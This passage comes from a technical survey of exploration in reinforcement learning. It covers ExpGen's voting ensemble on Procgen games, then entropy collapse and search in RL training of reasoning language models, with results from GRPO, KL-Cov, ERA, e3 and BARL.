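where $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks and $I$ measures how much information about the task the demonstrator uses. Reducing $I$ to a quarter lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator perform badly.

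Both effects appeared when a robot learned to insert pegs of two shapes and then tried two new ones. When the demonstrator was not blindfolded, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts with one new shape and 17% with the other. Moderate noise in the demonstrator's view raised these rates to 96% and 79%, but with heavy noise they were only 21% and 54%. Hiding only the shape of the hole from the demonstrator worked best, at 100% and 96%.

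These results support the claim that exploratory behavior is easier to transfer. They also fit the simpler explanation that the behavior depends on less of the level, since a blindfolded player can react only to what is nearby.

### Ten votes and a switch

An agent that tours the maze and avoids the cheese never wins, so ExpGen combines it with agents trained to win. It needs no new training algorithm:

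1. Train ten networks without memory on the task reward, using PPO or another standard method.
2. Train one network with memory on the exploration reward.
3. At each step of a new level, have each of the ten networks choose an action. If enough of them choose the same one, take it.
4. Otherwise, let the exploration network act for a random number of steps.

LEEP and ExpGen both train an ensemble of policies on the task reward. When the policies disagree, LEEP acts more randomly, while ExpGen switches to a separate policy that has learned to explore.

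ExpGen draws the length of each exploration phase from a geometric distribution. Half of the phases last one step, a quarter last two, an eighth last three, and so on. If the length were fixed, the agent could get stuck between two places, because the exploration network would move it away and the ensemble would always move it back.

For example, suppose the mouse is in a new maze and six votes are required. At first, nine networks choose right, and similar majorities take the mouse along a corridor to a fork. There, four networks choose up, three right and three down, so the exploration network takes over and moves the mouse up. The votes remain split, so it stays in control as the mouse reaches a dead end. Its memory includes the cells the mouse has visited, which lets it turn the mouse back and try the passage on the right. Around the next corner, the cheese is a few cells away. Eight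 networks choose the same direction, and the ensemble finishes the level.

A single PPO network that chose the wrong branch at the fork could keep returning to the dead end, because it has no memory of earlier visits. The exploration network couldn't finish the level alone, because it would avoid the cheese.

### Results on Procgen

Zisselman and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game in the easy setting, with 25 million steps for each network, and averaged ten runs. This table shows scores on held-out levels of eight games:

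| Game | Votes required | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Climber | 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Plunder | 2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
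| Leaper | 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

A solved level of Maze or Heist earns 10 points, so ExpGen's scores mean that it solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best. It solved 74% of new Heist levels, a particularly strong result given that Keshari's PPO agents did no better than random play on new levels of that game. But ExpGen also scored higher than PPO on Heist's training levels (9.4 compared with 6.1), so some of its improvement in Heist isn't specific to new levels.

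Zisselman and colleagues chose the number of votes required for agreement separately for each game, and their choices show where exploration at test time mattered. In Leaper and four other games they required one vote, so any choice counts as agreement and the exploration network never acts. In seven more games they required two. Even ten networks choosing at random among Procgen's 15 actions would produce at least one matching pair 98% of the time, so exploration is rare in those games too.

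ExpGen therefore explored regularly in only four games: Maze, Heist, Jumper and BigFish. In BigFish, exploring may have helped a little, but IDAAC's score was three times as high. The most useful skill in that game is probably recognizing fish whatever their color, and an agent doesn't learn that by touring the level.

Zisselman and colleagues write that all the methods they know of do poorly in Dodgeball, but EDE, published the same year, averaged 13.3 on held-out levels there. In Heist, however, ExpGen did better than EDE, scoring 7.4 to EDE's 1.5. Exploring during training and exploring at test time thus seem to help in different games, and combining them would be worth testing.

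Replacing PPO with IDAAC in the ensemble keeps most of the improvement in Maze and Heist and adds IDAAC's strengths in other games. This version averaged higher than IDAAC in ten of the 16 games, lower in four and the same in two, though most of the differences were small. Zisselman and colleagues estimate a 0.6 probability that ExpGen beats IDAAC.

### What the exploration policy adds

An ensemble could help even without the exploration network, so the most informative ablation replaces that network with random actions. In the Maze comparison, PPO scored 5.6, this version scored 6.2, and the full method scored 8.2. About three quarters of the improvement over PPO came from exploring purposefully instead of randomly. This ablation is much better evidence for the exploration policy than the comparison of percentage gaps.

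A simpler alternative is to train one agent on a weighted sum of the task and exploration rewards. The best version gave the exploration reward a weight of 0.1 and used a discount factor of 0.5. It beat PPO in Maze but did not beat ExpGen. This agent must balance the two goals in every state, while ExpGen can explore when uncertain and then pursue only the cheese.

*RLeXplore* (2024) reports similar experiments that combined the task reward with each of three established curiosity bonuses on 200 mazes. Scores ranged from 4.1 to 5.9, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 for earlier implementations of the same bonuses. A weak result with a combined reward may therefore be partly due to the implementation.

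Longer training doesn't close the gap between ExpGen and the other methods. After 50 million steps in Maze, ExpGen scored 8.3, LEEP 6.8 and PPO 5.8. IDAAC's test scores in Maze and Jumper stopped improving at around 25 million steps, even when training continued to 100 million.

### Eleven networks and a threshold

ExpGen needs much more data than the methods it beats. It trains eleven networks for 25 million steps each, or 275 million in total, while the four policies in LEEP's original tests shared 25 million. A smaller ensemble may be enough, since ExpGen still scored 8.0 in Maze with an ensemble of four networks instead of ten.

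In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) build an ensemble with less computation. They train one agent, then train several new networks to imitate it and average their outputs. Under strict assumptions about symmetries between levels, they prove a bound on test performance that improves with more networks and more varied imitation data. In their experiments, these ensembles generalized better than the original agent.

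It isn't clear that ExpGen could use these networks. ExpGen explores only when its networks disagree, and these all learn from the same teacher, so they might agree even when the teacher is wrong.

The vote threshold is harder to do without. If it is too low, the agent doesn't explore, and if it is too high, the ensemble can't finish the level. The paper reports test scores in its tuning results for Maze. If the researchers also used test scores to choose the thresholds, the reported results are somewhat optimistic. A developer who can't try the agent on new levels in advance would have to guess the threshold.

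The rule also counts actions with the same effect as separate votes. In Miner, three actions move the player left. If each of the ten networks independently picks one of these three uniformly at random, at least six pick the same one only 23% of the time, even though all ten would move the player left. The right threshold may therefore depend partly on how many duplicate actions a game has.

A single network can also do well with the same settings for all games. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) modified VSOP, a method that explores by randomly switching off parts of its network. They gave the agent the last 16 images instead of one and a larger network suited to short videos. VSOP's average normalized test score rose from 0.42 to 0.64. ExpGen with IDAAC averages about 0.58 on the usual Procgen scale,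 according to the scores in its paper.

The first stage of these changes, with eight images, didn't help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect enough useful new data for a larger network to learn from, but they didn't test that explanation thoroughly.

### When exploring is useless or dangerous

An agent can visit many states without learning what it needs to know. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a task with three states where one action reveals an unknown fact about the dynamics. Every policy that maximizes state entropy skips that action. It moves to a random state and stays there, which covers the states evenly over many runs but teaches the agent nothing.

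ExpGen measures coverage within a single episode, so an agent that stayed in one place wouldn't earn a high bonus. But the exploration network gets no reward for resolving the ensemble's disagreement. In Maze, covering ground eventually brings the mouse close to the cheese, where the ensemble is more likely to agree. In a task where the agent has to press a particular button to learn what to do, it might visit every room without pressing the button.

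*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains an agent to explore by having it practice reaching goals it sets for itself, without a task reward. The agent then has to adapt to new grid worlds. The designer still has to decide what counts as a goal, and this choice affects how well the agent generalizes to the new tasks.

The mouse can walk into a dead end and turn back, but a robot that explores near a staircase may fall and be unable to continue. ExpGen's exploration network learns some caution, because an accident that ends the episode also ends its bonuses. But it learns this only from accidents that happen in training, and the bonuses don't discourage damage that lets the episode continue.

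Zisselman and colleagues propose adding a second ensemble that estimates how much worse each action is than the alternatives, so that the agent can rule out actions that the ensemble's members agree are bad. They didn't test this. The estimates would also be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where ExpGen explores.

An uncertain agent can also ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lets agents in modified Procgen games call on a supervisor when they are uncertain, and measures how performance depends on the share of steps on which they ask. *YRC-Bench* (2025) provides tests for a similar problem, deciding when to let an expert take over in an unfamiliar environment. Asking for help avoids risky experiments, but someone has to be available to give it. If the agent judges its uncertainty by whether an ensemble disagrees, it also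 won't ask when all the networks make the same mistake, just as ExpGen won't explore in that case.

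## Entropy and exploration in training language models to reason

A language model working on a math problem writes down its failed attempts, so they remain in its context as it continues. Most of the game-playing agents lacked this kind of memory. In principle, memory makes random actions less important, but researchers who train these models with reinforcement learning still worry about entropy because it often falls nearly to zero early in training.

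### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

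$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO makes every token in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely, with the same kind of clipping as PPO. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

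Token entropy is the entropy of the policy's distribution over the whole vocabulary at one position in the text. Researchers usually report its average, which hides large differences between positions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote while solving competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of a coin flip between two tokens. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning can branch, while low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word or a formula.

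### Why entropy collapses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on math and coding problems. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. When nothing in the training preserved entropy, the validation score $R$ closely followed the curve

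$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal H} + b,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the average token entropy and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The score can't rise above $b-a$, because entropy can't fall below zero. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps, the researchers predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point. They acknowledge that other training setups show different patterns, so this isn't a universal law.

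Their explanation for the collapse is a formula for how entropy changes in one small update:

$$\Delta \mathcal H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a|s),\,A(s,a)\big),$$

where η is the learning rate. (This is the version for natural policy gradients, a close relative of the methods people use in practice.) Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already prefers also have higher advantages. Suppose it chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the likely token to 0.95 lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely one to 0.15 increases it to 0.42. A competent model's preferred tokens are usually good ones, so some loss of entropy is a normal result of learning.

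Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested which updates most affect entropy. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they left tokens of negative advantage out of training, and was 0.88 when they left out tokens of positive advantage. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping also affects entropy. The limit on making tokens less likely raises entropy, while the limit on making them more likely lowers it. One common remedy for low entropy, called clip-higher, loosens the second limit so that rare but useful tokens can become common.

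Entropy can also collapse when a model learns nothing useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that had to fix bugs in whole code repositories and almost always failed. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens.

### Entropy bonuses and penalties for leaving the starting model

Besides an entropy bonus, researchers can use a reference penalty, which subtracts $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the training objective, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The two are related, because entropy equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy. An entropy bonus therefore pulls the model toward choosing tokens uniformly at random, and a reference penalty pulls it toward its starting behavior. (The duality behind the guarantee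 for changed rewards applies to both.)

Uniform randomness is a much worse target for language than for a robot choosing among four directions. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100,000 others. This adds only 0.17 nats of entropy, but a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten nonsense tokens. *PAEC* (2026) makes the same objection to applying an entropy bonus everywhere.

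Cui and colleagues tried both an entropy bonus and a reference penalty. Entropy coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't produce better scores than the other settings. The reference penalty also stabilized entropy, but it lowered scores. *STARE* (2026) adds that entropy rewards can cause oscillations, and that sampling at a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse.

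Cui and colleagues then developed KL-Cov, which penalizes only the 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The penalty discourages large changes from the version of the model that just wrote the answers, rather than from the starting model. KL-Cov raised the average score across seven math benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The test problems were new but of much the same kind as the training problems.

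### Training on the uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues used entropy to decide which tokens to train on. They trained models on about 17,000 math problems without an entropy bonus, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that includes clip-higher. They compared updating the model on every token with updating it on only the 20% with the highest entropy.

Training on the uncertain tokens raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average over six math benchmarks from 66.6 to 70.7. The average rose by 3.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The largest model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, although it was trained mainly on math. But its math answers were 24% longer on average, so some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

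*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a minimum entropy into the update. Its method, ERA, averages the entropy of the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each answer. If that average is too low and the answer has a positive advantage, ERA calculates the update as if the model had been more confident than it was.

This raises entropy, although it sounds as if it should lower it. Suppose the model chooses token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, and both have the same positive advantage. In an ordinary update, the pushes toward A and B cancel out on average. ERA doubles the network's raw scores for the tokens, which turns A's 0.9 into 0.988. Because that is already almost 1, the update pushes only slightly toward A when A appears but strongly toward B when B appears, so B becomes more likely on average.

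Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, on the same collection of problems. ERA averaged 50.2 on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for GRPO and 46.6 for KL-Cov. The paper highlights a 37.4% improvement on AIME 2025, but this is an increase from 12.3 to 16.9, or about one and a half more of the 30 competition problems. On three benchmarks outside math (ARC-C, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro), ERA did 16.9% better than GRPO on average.

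### Low entropy and good scores

Jin and colleagues compared more methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it only on math, then tested it on five math benchmarks, on coding, and on following instructions. This table shows average scores for a single attempt:

| Method | Token entropy | Math | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
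| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 11.8 | 29.2 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 7.6 | 30.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 6.3 | 29.7 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 5.9 | 31.4 |

Ordinary GRPO had almost no entropy left, yet it did about as well in math as the methods that preserved entropy and much better in coding. Across training, the rank correlation with entropy was −0.89 for coding scores and 0.63 for instruction-following scores, so entropy had no consistent relationship with transfer to other domains. The coding result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on uncertain tokens helped with coding, though their model was larger and not specialized in math.

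*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposed the entropy term in the advantage to encourage longer and deeper reasoning. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the term made the collapse worse but produced one of the highest math scores. It probably worsens the collapse because it reinforces whichever token the model chose at an uncertain point, which makes the model more certain there next time.

The adaptive bonus adjusts its coefficient much as soft actor-critic does. With the target set to the model's entropy before training, scores on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. A model therefore doesn't have to lose entropy to improve, and Cui and colleagues' curve describes only training that doesn't control entropy.

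Low entropy did worsen calibration. After GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between those probabilities shrank. A positive entropy coefficient reduced this overconfidence, while a negative one increased it.

### Learning to search within one answer

A model can also explore within a single answer by trying an approach, checking it and trying another. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this and tested whether the models could use more tokens than they had been allowed in training.

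If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, and the model can always tell when it has succeeded, its chance of failing all $k$ attempts is $p^k$. When $p$ is 0.8, the model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Extra attempts help little if the model can't recognize a correct answer.

The researchers tested this with a small Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking a proposed equation is easier than finding one, and the trained model kept improving when it could write answers 8 to 16 times as long as in training. In multiplication, where the model was bad at checking its work, using 16 times as many tokens improved accuracy by at most 2%. After the researchers taught it to check its multiplication, longer answers helped on that task too.

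Updates from wrong answers are important for learning to search. When an answer is wrong, GRPO makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ends the answer. Some of that probability shifts to tokens that continue it, such as "Wait" followed by another check. If continuing leads to a correct answer, later updates reinforce it. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from wrong answers, entropy collapsed and the number of checks stopped growing. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that positive advantages drive entropy collapse.

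The token limit in training also mattered. A model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens was the best at that length but did no better with 32,000 than with 8,000, because training had penalized it for searches it couldn't finish within the limit. For their final model, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B without an entropy bonus, first on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with 16,000.

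This raised the model's score from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on another competition, HMMT 2025. The model's accuracy kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice the training limit, while other open models gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000.

### The Bayes-adaptive argument

Setlur and colleagues show that models can learn to search. *Beyond Markovian* argues that searching is the right behavior because a model that doesn't know which strategy suits a new problem gains by trying one and switching if it fails. Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt in this way, updating its beliefs about the environment as it acts. The paper's argument is close to the one about guessing image labels, and it cites the epistemic POMDP.

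The paper's example is a tree with four possible answers, each equally likely to be correct. A policy that commits to one answer succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that rules out each wrong answer and tries another always succeeds eventually. The first policy's chance of success shrinks exponentially as levels are added to the tree, which is why the paper claims that adapting can be exponentially better.

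The comparison somewhat understates how well memoryless policies can do, because it excludes random retries. Random guessing would take four tries on average, compared with 2.5 for elimination.

A language model can work by elimination because its text records its earlier attempts. For the label-guessing agent, the episode continuing means that the guess was certainly wrong. A language model gets no such signal at test time and has to check its own answers, which is why the ability to do so mattered so much in Setlur and colleagues' experiments.

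Having a memory also doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use it. *Beyond Markovian* tested a model trained with GRPO that could write at most 32 tokens per answer. The model stopped reasoning and just gave answers. It matched the training accuracy of a version allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems. Memorizing the training answers had made searching unnecessary, much as the game agent that could identify every training level never had to practice handling uncertainty.

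The paper's algorithm, BARL, more directly encourages the model to search. For each training problem, the model writes five chains of reasoning, and their final answers serve as hypotheses about the correct answer. BARL values each reasoning step by averaging over these hypotheses and the true answer. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model rates it as plausible, and less if the rewards so far don't match those the hypothesis predicts.

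| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

(Average accuracy on four math benchmarks over three training runs.)

The important comparison is with the method in the middle column, which uses BARL's reward for steps that make the correct answer more likely but leaves out the hypotheses. For the two Qwen models, this reward accounts for more than half of BARL's advantage over GRPO, and the Bayesian part adds only 0.6 or 0.7 points.

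BARL also needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO to reach a given accuracy. Reconsidering more often didn't by itself make a model more accurate, since the untrained model reconsidered more often than the BARL model but solved fewer problems.

### Does training narrow the range of solutions?

Randomness still matters when a model writes many separate answers to the same problem. The model writes each answer without access to the others, so each one is like a guess by an agent without memory. Researchers measure success with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 64 attempts falls to 6%.

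*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the term "pass@k inversion" for training that improves a model's success rate on a single attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. According to the paper, the lost problems are ones the starting model solved only occasionally. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Cui and colleagues partly agree, but attribute the limitation to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

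The evidence is mixed. Even with 32 attempts, Setlur and colleagues' model improved slightly on its starting point, from 65.2% to 67.2% on AIME 2025 and from 54.9% to 56.1% on HMMT 2025. In Jin and colleagues' study, most methods raised pass@64 in math and all but one raised it in coding, but every method lowered it in instruction following, from 80.5% to 72.9% or less. Training on math alone can therefore narrow a model's behavior in one domain while broadening what it can solve in others. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a different kind of training gave broader coverage than GRPO, and recommends measuring both single and repeated attempts.

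In November 2026, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, showed why total entropy is a poor measure of this narrowing. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the entropy of a model's complete answers $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = h(p) + p\,H(Y|\text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(Y|\text{wrong}),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong.

Entropy can fall further when training improves a model than when it makes the model lose a useful strategy. Suppose a model is right half the time, using two strategies equally often, and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is 2.08 nats. If training makes it right 90% of the time and it keeps both strategies, entropy falls to 1.16. If it is still right only half the time but loses one of the strategies, entropy falls only to 1.73.

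Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods. Average entropy didn't predict which method would score best. Wrong answers generally had higher token entropy than correct ones, even among answers to the same question. A method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. Preserving entropy didn't guarantee stable training. The larger model's accuracy under Clip-Cov, a method related to KL-Cov, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers ran into the length limit.

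To measure narrowing more directly, the researchers grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies for each problem. Every trained model they could score lost some variety, keeping between 84% and almost 100% of its pre-training-run number. GTPO kept the least at both model sizes. It also had the lowest pass@64 on MATH500, which fell from 92.8% to 85.6% at one size and from 94.8% to 89.6% at the other.

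However, four of the six smaller models had a slightly higher pass@64 after training, despite using fewer strategies. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this pattern is based on five or six methods per model size, with one training run for each.
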